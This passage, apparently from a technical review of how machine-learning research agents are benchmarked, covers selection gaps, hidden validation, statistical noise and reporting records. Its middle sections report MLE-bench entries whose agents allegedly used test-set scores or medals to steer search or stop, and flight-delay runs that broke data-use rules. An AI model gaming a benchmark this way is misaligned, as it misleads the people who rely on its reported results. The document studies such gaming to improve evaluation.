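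Toledo and colleagues measured the gap on the 22 Lite competitions. They built AIRA-dojo, software for running research agents, and used it to vary two parts of an agent separately. The *operators* are the prompts and procedures that have the model draft, debug or improve a program. The *search policy* determines which program to work on next. Greedy search always continues from the best program so far. Monte Carlo tree search also returns to less explored programs, and evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and sometimes combines two of them. In the experiment on selection, every agent ran DeepSeek-R1 for up to 24 hours with one H200 GPU.

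The agents normally used validation scores both to guide the search and to choose the submission. When the team used test scores only for the final choice, medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points over the normal procedure. When it also used test scores during the search, the total gain was 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search, and 15 and 16.6 for two greedy agents. A better final choice was therefore enough to get the whole gain for the tree and evolutionary agents, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents. In many runs, the agent had already written a program good enough for a medal but submitted a different one.

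The gain from hindsight is larger than the paper's main improvement, in which Toledo and colleagues used new operators and tree search to raise the medal rate by 8.1 points, from 39.6% to 47.7%. The new operators prompt the model for simple programs first and more complex ones later, and show it only the most relevant earlier attempts. Researchers could therefore have reported a higher score than the new agent's by running the old agent unchanged and selecting its best candidate in hindsight.

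More searching doesn't necessarily close the gap. Over 20 repetitions of AIDE, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising for 24 hours, while the true medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. Allowing several submissions helped much more. Taking the three candidates with the best validation scores and counting whichever did best on the test set raised medal rates by about 10 points. Scores from benchmarks that accept three final submissions therefore shouldn't be listed beside scores from benchmarks that accept only one.

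Researchers can also choose among whole runs after seeing the test results. In the October 2025 version of FML-bench, Zou and colleagues ran each agent three times and reported the run with the best test result. The 2026 version described earlier uses validation scores for selection within each run, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### How the submission rule can change a ranking

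Reporting every agent's best candidate can make a comparison unfair because some agents gain much more from it than others. In Brilliantov and colleagues' tests on 29 competitions, the selection gap was 1.9 percentile points for Malena, which ran as a single long coding session, and 6.8 for the version that started over each time and kept the best result. Choosing the best candidate in hindsight would therefore move the second agent about 5 points closer to Malena.

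The team suggests that Malena chooses well because it reuses the same validation procedure throughout a session, which makes its scores easier to compare. An agent that starts over may split the data differently each time, so the program with the highest validation score may just have had the easiest validation set.

The table shows the same problem in the tests on 14 harder competitions. "Submitted" is the result of the agent's own choice, and "best" is the result if the choice were made with hindsight.

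| Version of Malena | Percentile, submitted | Percentile, best | Medal rate, submitted (%) | Medal rate, best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 | 69.3 | 55.7 | 60.4 |
| One session with subagents | 63.6 | 67.4 | 45.2 | 47.0 |
| Three separate sessions | 67.8 | 71.8 | 52.4 | 60.7 |
| Three sessions exchanging messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 33.3 | 53.0 |

When the best candidates were scored instead of the submitted ones, the medal rate of the sessions that exchanged messages was only 7 points below that of the single session, rather than 22, and their percentile ranks were nearly level. The sessions that exchanged messages produced good programs but often submitted worse ones. Reporting only the best candidates would have hidden most of this harm, while reporting only the submitted ones could have led readers to conclude wrongly that the sessions were bad at writing programs.

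The three separate sessions produced slightly better candidates than the single session but had no clear advantage after selection. Developers of parallel agents may therefore gain more by improving how they compare results across sessions than by adding another session.

### AIRA2's hidden evaluation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed AIRA2 to reduce errors in the final choice. Before the search begins, AIRA2 randomly splits the labelled data into three parts, and it uses the same split for every candidate and every seed.

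| Share of labelled data | Use | Who sees the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Training programs | The agent |
| 10% | Scoring programs during the search | Only the evaluation software |
| 10% | Choosing the final program | Only the evaluation software |

When a worker submits a program, the evaluation software runs it in a separate container and returns its score on the first hidden part. The agent can't report its own score. When time runs out, the software uses the second hidden part, which played no role in the search, to choose the final submission. It also scores each program on the test set for later analysis, but doesn't send these scores to the workers or to the program that directs the search.

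This arrangement prevents several faults that occur when programs report their own scores. A bug can give a program a perfect validation score regardless of its predictions, and the search then keeps building on that program. Software may also misread the score in a program's output. If each program makes its own random split, the search can keep an ordinary program because its validation examples happened to be easy.

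To test the protocol's value, the team ran AIRA2 without it and let the agent validate its own programs. The table gives mean percentile ranks on the 30 competitions. All runs used Gemini 3.0 and eight GPUs.

| Hours | With hidden evaluation | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives the differences as 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, but its results table implies 15.0 and 19.7. The medal rates for the version without hidden evaluation are consistent with 101 runs, more than the planned 90. Some competitions may therefore have had extra runs, and a different way of averaging them could explain the mismatch. The mismatch is too small to affect the conclusion, since the standard error of the 24-hour difference is about 5.5 points. Removing the protocol lowered AIRA2's score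 at 24 hours by as much as removing seven of its eight GPUs did.

### Noise or overfitting

Toledo and colleagues attributed the gap between validation and test results to *overfitting*. An agent overfits when it adapts its programs to peculiarities of the validation data that don't occur in the test data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, now argue that most of the problem came from noisy and inconsistent evaluation.

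The team argues that AIRA2 was not overfitting the data that guides its search, because programs chosen on that data kept improving on the test set for 72 hours. Overfitting should have made them worse as the search continued. It also made little difference whether the team chose the final program with the data used in the search or with the untouched 10%. At 24 hours, the chosen program was only about 4 percentile points behind the best candidate in hindsight.

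This is good evidence that AIRA2 doesn't overfit much under hidden evaluation. It's weaker evidence about earlier agents, which could see their validation labels and write their own scoring code, because hiding the labels makes overfitting harder. The protocol also fixes the data split, moves scoring outside the agent and separates the data used for search from the data used to choose the final submission. Removing these features one at a time would show which of them matter.

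The 3-hour result also complicates the explanation. The difference between runs with and without the protocol was already 16.5 points, so most of the benefit came early and only a little came from preventing a decline in long searches. Without the protocol, the percentile rank barely changed between 24 and 72 hours. Eight GPUs can test many programs in 3 hours, which is plenty of time for a lucky score to send the search in the wrong direction.

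The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If noise is the main problem, a fixed split and reliable scoring code should be enough, and AIRA2 could probably use its final 10% for training. If overfitting is the main problem, the agent needs fresh data for the final choice. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more compute.

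Noisy evaluation can also distort comparisons between scaffolds. Toledo and colleagues found that tree and evolutionary search did no better than greedy search when all three used AIDE's operators. Hambardzumyan and colleagues consider this result confounded by evaluation noise. A better search policy may not produce better results when the scores guiding it are unreliable.

AIRA2's hidden scores come from training data, so using them doesn't break MLE-bench's rules. Since other agents could use the same protocol, a comparison of search methods should use it for every agent. Bespoke Labs does something similar in its AutoResearch benchmark. Each agent can submit as often as it likes during a 24-hour run and gets a validation score every time, but it never sees the hidden test scores.

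### The dispute over test scores on MLE-bench

MLE-bench entrants grade their own runs, so an agent's software is technically able to grade every candidate and use the results. In February 2026, hundredwz submitted results for LoongFlow and its source code. Another participant, AtrixTang, read the code and objected that it scored each program against the test answers and used those scores to decide which programs to develop further.

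AtrixTang argued that the longer such an agent runs, the more information it extracts from the answers, so its score no longer measures how well its programs handle new data. A maintainer accepted the entry on 20 February, and the leaderboard at first only marked LoongFlow and Disarray as having known leakage. According to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, they were moved to the separate table on 23 March.

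After the move, the participant who opened issue 138 examined the code and papers of the other entries and alleged that at least two more agents had used test scores.

| Agent | Medal rate (%) | Allegation or disclosure | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 77.78 | Its team reported using test feedback, according to issue 138 | Separate |
| LoongFlow | 62.66 | Its code used test scores to guide the search, according to AtrixTang | Separate |
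| Famou-Agent (three entries) | 43.56, 59.56 and 64.44 | Its published code used test scores and medals to guide the search, according to issue 138 | Main |
| Leeroo | 50.67 | It graded every submission and stopped after a medal, according to issue 138 | Main |

A participant reported in issue 138 that the only MLE-bench scoring code in the Famou-Agent repository added a bonus of 1, 2 or 3 points for a bronze, silver or gold medal on the test set. The participant also reported that the repository's contents disappeared on 15 March, although earlier copies remained available.

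Famou-Agent's developers at Baidu had said that their agent used feedback only from a separate validation set. Machine Heart, in an article favourable to Baidu, reports that the 64.44% result used no private feedback or outside data. The published code may not be the code that produced the submitted results, and participants in the discussion of BenMyoung's entry disagreed about whether the repository covered version 2.0. The public evidence therefore raises a serious question about the Famou-Agent scores but doesn't settle it.

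If the allegation is correct, test feedback could also explain part of the apparent lead this agent had, as FM-Agent 2.0, over the one-GPU version of AIRA2.

The Leeroo case is different because, according to issue 138, the team's paper openly describes the stopping rule. The participant regards a simple medal signal as less serious than a continuous score, but the medal signal can be just as valuable for raising the medal rate. If an agent stops at its first medal and submits that program, it wins a medal whenever any candidate has earned one, which is the same as choosing the submission with hindsight.

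Toledo and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much test feedback can add. On the Lite competitions, Disarray scored 90.9%, 10.6 points above the best entries on the main table (80.3%). Using test scores added 9.4 to 16.6 points for the AIRA-dojo agents on the same competitions, so feedback could account for Disarray's entire lead. However, those agents were weaker and had more room to improve, so their gains can't be used to correct Disarray's score.

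### Questions about CobraAgent

The discussion of CobraAgent, BenMyoung's entry, shows how hard it is to verify compliance after a run. A participant noticed that CobraAgent checked the format of its files with the full grading command, which outputs the score and any medal, instead of MLE-bench's format checker. BenMyoung answered that the team had started with this command because it was convenient, and that its software discarded the output before replying to the agent. The number of calls per run ranged from five or fewer to more than 20.

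The published code fits this explanation, since the function returns only whether the file is valid. But the part that runs the command isn't public, and the team saved its output for debugging. Complete logs of what the agent received would show whether the explanation is correct. The team could have avoided the question by using the official checker.

Another participant asked about AI4Code, where CobraAgent scored between 0.855 and 0.861. The bronze threshold was 0.853, and no other agent had scored above 0.836. The participant listed six design features that CobraAgent's program shared with the winning Kaggle solution from 2022, but noted that a model could have learned the solution from public text during training, without improper help during the run. A rule against looking up solutions can't prevent this, and the similarity between the programs doesn't show how the agent arrived at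 its own.

### Why penalising disclosure rewards silence

Suppose two teams use test scores. One says so and publishes its code, while the other publishes only its results. If the maintainers move the first entry and assume that the second follows the rules, only the honest team loses its place, which gives future entrants a reason to disclose less. Issue 138 makes this criticism and reports that only 15 of the 28 entries on the main table had a complete public implementation.

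The participant proposed returning all entries to one table, with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback. AtrixTang had argued against this because results obtained with test scores measure something else, and a label wouldn't make them comparable. The size of the gains in AIRA-dojo supports ranking those entries separately. The columns would still be useful if they distinguished "not verified" from "no feedback", so that an entry with private code didn't get the same status as one that outsiders had checked.

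By May, an entry by warlockee began with a statement that its software didn't expose the agent to signals from the test set. If such a statement is required, a team that used test scores can't just stay silent and has to admit it or lie, but the requirement doesn't prove that the statement is true. With submissions paused, BenMyoung planned to update the CobraAgent entry once the maintainers published new criteria. The 64.44% Famou-Agent score still topped the main table that the ScienceFlow team copied in August, so the maintainers had apparently not acted on the allegation by then.

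### Submission rules in other benchmarks and contests

Organisers of other benchmarks and contests have chosen very different rules for the final submission.

| Benchmark or contest | Result that counts |
|---|---|
| MLE-bench | One submission, chosen without test scores |
| FML-bench, 2025 version | The best of three runs on the test set |
| NatureBench | The best test score from any number of checks |
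| DrivenData contest | Each entrant's best submission on the data that decides the prizes |
| AIcrowd contest | Up to two chosen submissions, rerun on new test cases |

In DrivenData's *How to pick which submission is used as the final one*, the contest organiser explains that the platform automatically selects the best submission. One entrant wanted to nominate a more robust submission instead, and another objected that counting every submission encourages brute force. With noisy data, entrants could keep submitting small variations until one scored well by chance. Automatic selection protects entrants from choosing a bad final submission, but it also means they don't have to judge which one is best.

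The organisers of a 2026 contest describe a stricter procedure in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question*. Each team can select up to two submissions, which the organisers rerun on newly generated test cases. If a submission did well on the earlier tests by luck, its advantage should disappear in the rerun. This works when organisers can generate new cases easily. MLE-bench has a fixed amount of data for each competition, but its maintainers could withhold the answers and grade the final files themselves. ARC Prize goes further and runs the models itself, which gives it more control over what they see.

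Hidden tests don't solve every problem with data use. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives two reasons for dropping that benchmark, training on published solutions and faulty tests. OpenAI examined 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Feedback from hidden tests would especially help an agent's score on such tasks, because the agent could replace a correct solution with one that passes the faulty test.

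### Saving every candidate

Researchers who rerun several agents can avoid most of these problems by deciding on the data, the retraining rule and the number of final submissions before they start. They should keep the test answers on a different machine, give every agent the same format checker, and log each call to the checker and its reply. They should also use the same hidden validation data for all the agents if they are comparing search methods, but when they are comparing complete systems, each agent can split the labelled data in its own way.

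Saving the test predictions and validation score of every candidate takes little extra work. After the runs, researchers can grade all the predictions without using a GPU again. They can then report the submitted result as the main score, with the best candidate's result beside it. If two agents' best candidates score similarly but their submitted scores differ, the difference probably comes from how the agents choose which candidate to submit.

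Researchers can use the same files to estimate how much of the hindsight gain is luck. They can divide the test examples randomly in half, choose the best candidate on one half and score it on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. Suppose an agent's own submissions are 70% accurate on average, its best candidates in hindsight reach 76%, and the candidates chosen on one half reach 73% on the other. About half of the 6-point gap would then be luck, and a better selection method could recover only the other 3 points.

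## Telling a real difference from run-to-run variation

An agent's score would change if researchers reran the agent on the same tasks or replaced the tasks with others of the same kind. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls variation between reruns *prediction noise* and variation from the choice of tasks *data noise*. On MLE-bench, the choice of tasks adds far more variation to a single agent's score than reruns do, but the leaderboard's error bars cover only reruns.

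### Rerun error and task error

A *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured score and the average that endless repetition would give. If every repetition used new tasks, an agent that solves a share p of N tasks would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A score of 62% on 75 tasks has a standard error of 5.6 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 51% to 73%.

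The errors on the MLE-bench leaderboard are much smaller. Chan and colleagues ask entrants to run at least three seeds and report the mean with one standard error. LoongFlow has 62.66 ± 0.76, MLEvolve 61.33 ± 1.33 and PiEvolve's 24-hour entry 61.33 ± 0.77. These errors are calculated from the spread of the seeds' total scores. Every seed runs on the same 75 competitions, so if those competitions happen to suit an agent, all its scores rise and the error doesn't grow. Running more seeds barely helps. For MLEvolve, averaging three seeds reduces the 5.6 points to about 5.3, and an unlimited number would leave about 5.1.

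The rerun error is enough to support a claim that one agent wins more medals on these 75 competitions, but a claim that it is better at machine-learning competitions in general also requires the task error. The task error is only a rough guide, because the 75 competitions are not a random sample from a larger set. Some are also closely related, such as the English and Russian versions of a text normalisation task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for *clustered* standard errors, which account for agents' tendency to succeed or fail together on related tasks.

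Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the rerun error. With so few, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, so MLEvolve's ± 1.33 becomes ± 5.7. Disarray's error on Lite is 0.00 because all its seeds won the same number of medals, but a fourth seed could still differ. For LoongFlow and PiEvolve, missing runs were counted as failures, so their errors partly measure how many runs were missing.

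### How much reruns vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick its most likely next token, didn't remove the variation. Rounding differences in the software that serves the model can still change which token it picks.

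One different token can change the rest of an attempt. In two runs on a task from the Django web framework, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. In one run, it then wrote "Let me search", searched a single file and patched the wrong place. In the other, it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory and produced a correct fix.

The share of tasks that switch between pass and fail from one run to the next gives a quick estimate of the rerun error. If that share is f and the attempts are independent, the standard deviation of a single run's score is

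$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{2N}}$$

If 13% of tasks switch between passing and failing from one run to the next, the standard deviation of a single run's score is 2.9 percentage points on 75 tasks and 1.1 on 500. The switches often come from only some of the tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, one agent ran five times on 32 test cases. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16.

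Variation between runs matters most to a team that tests agents on a single task of its own. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and scored the results by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, while the best and worst pairings' averages differed by 0.0095. When they compared two agents with the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

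Grading can add noise too. In *Accelerate Bench*, where agents speed up programs, regrading the same finished programs changed an agent's total score by about 1.5 points (one standard deviation). Rerunning the agent changed it by 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview.

### Comparing two systems task by task

Suppose systems A and B each attempt the same 75 tasks once. Both systems solve 40 of the tasks, only A solves another 8, only B solves another 5, and neither solves the remaining 22. A therefore scores 64% and B scores 60%, a gap of 4 percentage points.

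The 62 tasks with the same outcome can't show which system is better, so the comparison depends on the other 13. If the systems were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 13 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 5, in either direction:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=8}^{13}\binom{13}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{13} \approx 0.58$$

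Equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven 58% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that A is better. With 13 such tasks, the split would have to be at least 11 to 2, a gap of 12 points, to reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

Comparing the systems task by task is still much better than comparing two separate scores. If A and B had attempted different sets of 75 tasks, the standard error of the gap would be 7.9 points. Using the same tasks reduces it to 4.8, because a hard task lowers both scores and leaves the gap unchanged. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends paired comparisons in general, since they add precision without extra runs.

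With several seeds, researchers can average each system's results on each task before subtracting. Brilliantov and colleagues do this in their study of Malena. For T tasks, the difference between A and B is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\bar{x}_{A,t}-\bar{x}_{B,t}\right)$$

where the two terms in brackets are the systems' average results on task t. To get an interval, they use a *bootstrap*, which imitates new experiments by drawing from the existing results:

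1. Keep the list of tasks fixed.
2. For each task and system, draw as many results as there are seeds, with replacement, so that the same seed can appear more than once.
3. Recalculate the difference.
4. Repeat many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the interval for a difference excludes zero, run-to-run variation alone is unlikely to explain the difference. For example, Malena's medal rate was 6.6 points higher than the rate for the search rule that balances promising solutions against less explored ones, with an interval from 0.4 to 12.9. Malena did better in 7 competitions, worse in 3 and the same in 19.

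This interval applies only to those 29 competitions, and it is probably too narrow. A bootstrap that draws from only three seeds underestimates the rerun error by about 18% on average, and a correction of that size would make this interval include zero. With the tasks fixed and the seeds drawn separately, differences in difficulty don't widen the intervals, so pairing can't narrow them by cancelling those differences out, as Brilliantov and colleagues say it does. Pairing adds precision when the aim is to generalise to other tasks.

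For that purpose, the bootstrap should resample whole tasks with all their results. *Accelerate Bench* resampled its 32 tasks 10,000 times to compare 16 agents with one run each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Claude Opus 5.5 by 8.0 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 17.3. Only 64 of the 120 pairs of agents had intervals that excluded zero. These intervals include most of the rerun noise as well as task variation, because each task's result comes from a separate noisy run, although the paper describes them as covering task variation only. They would miss only a disturbance that affected many tasks at once, such as degraded service from the model's provider.

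### An unchanged rerun as a yardstick

Rerunning an agent with the same scaffold changes some task outcomes, so a new scaffold will change some even if it is no better than the old one. To check for a real effect, researchers can run the old scaffold twice and the new one once. If the new scaffold affects which tasks the agent can solve, more outcomes should differ between the old and new scaffolds than between the two runs of the old one.

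In Liu and Han's main comparison of coding scaffolds, swapping one scaffold for another changed the outcome on the same share of tasks as rerunning the same scaffold. On their larger set of tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, swapping changed the outcome on 6.9% to 7.8% of tasks, and rerunning on 6.3% to 7.6%. In 12 cases, exactly one of the two scaffolds solved the task in each of two runs. The same scaffold succeeded both times in 5 of these cases and the successful scaffold changed in 7, about what would be expected by chance.

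A rerun can also show that an apparent lead is not real. In the first run on the larger set, all three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference even after correcting for testing several pairs. Averaged over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A team that had done only the second run could have published the 3.4-point gap as an effect of the scaffold.

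The yardstick can miss small improvements spread over many tasks. If A and B succeed on a task with probabilities p_A and p_B, then on average

$$\text{switches between A and B}=\text{switches between reruns}+\overline{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

where "switches between reruns" is the average for the two systems and the bar means an average over tasks. Suppose a new scaffold raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% on every task. The score rises by 10 points, but the extra switches amount to only 1% of tasks. Researchers should therefore look at the direction of the switches as well as their number. Ten switches that all favour the new scaffold are strong evidence for it, even if a rerun also produces ten.

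### Reporting the best run

Reporting the best of several runs raises a score without improving the agent, as does choosing among candidates by test score within one run. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, typical of Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, those gaps are 1.3, 1.7 and 2.3 points. In one of their setups, Qwen3-32B solved 23.9% of tasks on average over ten runs and 26.4% in its best run. A paper that compared its own best run with a rival's average could therefore report a 2.5-point gain even if the two agents were identical.

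The best run is also more likely than the others to have broken the rules. In the flight-delay study, 10 of 312 runs used data in ways the task forbade, including the seven highest-scoring runs. Excluding all 10 lowered the best AUC from 0.829 to 0.770 but barely changed the spread between the pairings' averages.

Someone who needs one good program can reasonably make several attempts and keep the best. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected the rule-breaking programs and used separate evaluation data to choose the best of three attempts. This raised the median AUC on hidden data from 0.741 to 0.749. However, three attempts are far too few to rank the agents.

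In version 1.0, *Accelerate Bench* ran eight of its 12 agents three times on every task and reported the run with the median reward on each task, not the best run. It ran the other four only once because of the cost. For three agents, the table shows the effect of reporting the median run. A round is one run of all 32 tasks.

| Agent | Three rounds (%) | Mean (%) | Reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
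| Hy4-Preview | 34.6, 32.7, 40.2 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.4, 22.2, 29.1 | 25.6 | 27.3 |
| Hy3 | 11.2, 12.1, 12.2 | 11.8 | 9.8 |

The rule prevented the team from reporting 40.2% for Hy4-Preview, but it gave Hy3 a lower score than any of its three rounds. If an agent succeeds on a task in only one of three runs, the median run is a failure and the one success doesn't count. An agent with a 30% chance of passing a task has only a 22% chance of a passing median run, while an agent with a 70% chance of passing has a 78% chance. The median can therefore exaggerate the gap between a strong agent and a weak one. The mean of all runs avoids this and uses more of the data.

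In version 1.1, each of the 16 agents has one scored run per task. If an infrastructure fault stops a run, a replacement run chosen in advance counts, whatever its result. These rules prevent anyone from picking a favourable run, but scoring only one run leaves more noise in each score than averaging several would.

### How many tasks and seeds a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting. A common target is 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level if the gap is real. With the tasks held fixed, each agent needs about

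$$n=\frac{16\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

seeds, where s is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the gap. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 2-point gap takes 9 runs per agent and a 1-point gap takes 36. For the agents in the flight-delay study, the same formula gives 39 to 113 runs each.

A claim about other tasks of the same kind needs enough tasks as well as enough seeds. If both systems attempt every task k times, the number of tasks is roughly

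$$N=\frac{8\,(m+r/k)}{\delta^2}$$

where r is the share of outcomes that switch between reruns and m is the extra share that switch between the two systems. The table assumes two scaffolds running the same model, with 13% of outcomes switching between reruns and 14% between scaffolds, close to what Liu and Han found. Its second column uses a standard deviation of 2.3 points, calculated from MLEvolve's published error.

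| Gap (points) | Seeds per agent on the same 75 tasks | Tasks with one run each | Tasks with three runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 2,800 | 1,070 |
| 5 | 4 | 450 | 170 |
| 10 | 1 | 110 | 43 |

These are approximations, and small experiments need somewhat more. A single run can't show how much an agent's results vary, so three seeds are a sensible minimum even for large gaps. *DeltaSelect* (2026) notes that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task.

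With 75 tasks and three seeds, a comparison between two such scaffolds can reliably detect a gap of about 7.5 points or more on tasks of the same kind. For two different models, where Liu and Han found that 26% of outcomes switched, the gap must be about 13.5 points. Extra seeds help less here because the models really do succeed on different tasks, and only more tasks can average out those differences. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that adding tasks still can't settle a ranking that changes with the scaffold.

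### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the experiment was too small. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, one run of each scaffold could not reach 80% power, however large the real gap. A real difference of 13 points would have been significant only about half the time.

To show that two systems are practically equivalent, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would ignore, and check whether the whole 90% interval for the gap lies within it. In the example with 8 wins for A and 5 for B, the 90% interval runs from about −4 to +12 points. The data therefore show neither that A is better nor that the systems are equivalent within 5 points.

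Liu and Han had enough data to show that Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent are equivalent within 2 points on average over four models. The 90% interval for the average difference ran from −0.9 to +1.2 points. For single models, they used a 5-point margin, which they had tightened from 10 points after running the larger set of tasks. It would have been better to fix the margin beforehand, although the change made the test stricter.

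In the Malena study, two of the search rules had the same average medal rate, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −5.7 to +5.7 points. Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their intervals are too wide to support strong claims about effect size, but they consider the weaker claim that Malena is no worse than its rivals well supported. That claim only requires the lower end of the interval for Malena's lead to stay within the margin allowed for "no worse". On percentile rank, the interval for its lead over the balanced search rule ran from −1.1 to +5.9, so Malena could be about a point worse on those competitions but is unlikely to be much worse.

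## Reporting a result and handling baselines that cannot be rerun

If a paper leaves out the conditions behind a comparison, even a well-matched one, readers can't tell whether the agents had the same model, budget and data, and other researchers can't repeat the runs. Publishing a short record of those conditions beside each score solves much of this problem, and takes little work if researchers fill it in while the agents are running.

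### A record for one agent

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of public institutes in nine countries and the EU. Its *Best Practice* (2026) lists what evaluators should keep with their results, including full logs, the model's version and provider, the commit hash (which identifies an exact version of the code), and all settings for prompts, models and scoring. An agent's record needs extra fields for the machines, data and selection rules it used. The record below is for Finch, an invented agent that attempted each of the 22 Lite competitions in MLE-bench three times.

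| Field | Entry for Finch | Doubt it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Official Lite list, benchmark commit 9c41e07, no repairs | Did Finch face easier or repaired tasks? |
| Model | Release of 3 June 2026 from the developer's own service, high reasoning effort, same model for helper calls | Did a newer release or a stronger helper raise the score? |
| Scaffold | Commit 4f2a9c1, tuned on ten Kaggle competitions outside MLE-bench | Which version ran, and did its developers tune it on the test tasks? |
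| Budget set | 24 hours and 20 million tokens per run, one attempt | Did Finch get more chances than its rivals? |
| Budget spent | Mean of 22.4 hours and 11.8 million tokens; 5 of 66 runs reached the token limit | Did the limit determine the score? |
| Hardware | One A10 GPU with 24 GB, 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory, one run per machine | Could Finch run more experiments per hour? |
| Data and web access | Competition files and a fixed list of pretrained models; no web search; format checker only | Could Finch look up solutions or see test scores? |
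| Retraining | Chosen program retrained on all the labelled data | Did the final programs learn from different amounts of data? |
| Selection rule | One submission, with the best score on a fixed 20% validation set | Did anyone choose by test score? |
| Seeds and result | Medals in 15, 16 and 15 competitions, or 69.7% of runs | Is this an average or the best run? |
| Failed runs | Two ran out of memory and count as no medal; one lost its connection, and its replacement counts under a rule set in advance | Did the team drop its bad runs? |
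| Logs | Full logs, grading reports and every candidate's test predictions, all public | Can outsiders check the other entries? |
| Cost | $9.40 for the model and $28.00 for the machine per run, at September 2026 prices | Did Finch win by spending more? |

The record should include the provider because a model's name doesn't always identify what ran. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice and kept the same name. Services that resell access to many models could also supply differently compressed versions under one name.

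The scaffold field covers tuning as well as the code version. The International Network suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark's items for tuning and saving the other 20–30% for the final result. It calls this split a rule of thumb, and the split doesn't suit a small agent benchmark. On Lite, it would leave only four to seven competitions for the final result. Finch's developers therefore tuned it on competitions from outside the benchmark.

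Researchers who don't know an entry should write "not recorded" instead of leaving it blank, so that readers don't assume the default setting. When a paper compares several agents, each needs its own column. If two columns differ only in the scaffold and the results, the scaffold comparison is matched.

A record can also be wrong, as BenMyoung's original statement about network access was. Logs let outsiders check such statements, but public logs can leak a benchmark's answers into the training data of later models. Princeton University's *HAL*, the website of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reduces this risk by encrypting its logs and providing a script to decrypt them.

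### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is the fullest attempt so far to compare agents through independent matched runs. Kapoor and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task. The runs cost about $40,000 in total.

All the runs used the same evaluation software. A scaffold only has to provide one function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL's software starts the machines, runs tasks in parallel on hundreds of them, logs every model call and adds up the costs. This cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

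HAL's comparisons between models are better matched than its comparisons between scaffolds. On most benchmarks, all models ran in the same scaffold, which was made for that benchmark. On CORE-Bench and a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the team also tried a general-purpose scaffold with the same models. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 20 of 24 comparisons, and the general-purpose one was cheaper in 20.

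The paper's example of how much scaffolds affect cost is less convincing, because the models differed as well as the scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, GPT-5 cost $171 with a scaffold called SeeAct, and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 with one called Browser-Use, though their accuracy differed by only two points. Some of that ninefold difference in cost may come from the models.

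HAL's best-known finding comes from comparing lower and higher reasoning effort for four models, in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong because the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, the higher setting would still give lower accuracy in at least 21 of the 36 combinations about one time in five. The data therefore show that more effort didn't reliably help, but not that it lowered accuracy.

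The finding may not apply to much larger reasoning budgets either. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant 4,096 reasoning tokens, whereas AISI's later study of inference compute allowed millions of tokens per task. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many tokens its effort settings allow, so "high" may mean a quite different budget for o4-mini.

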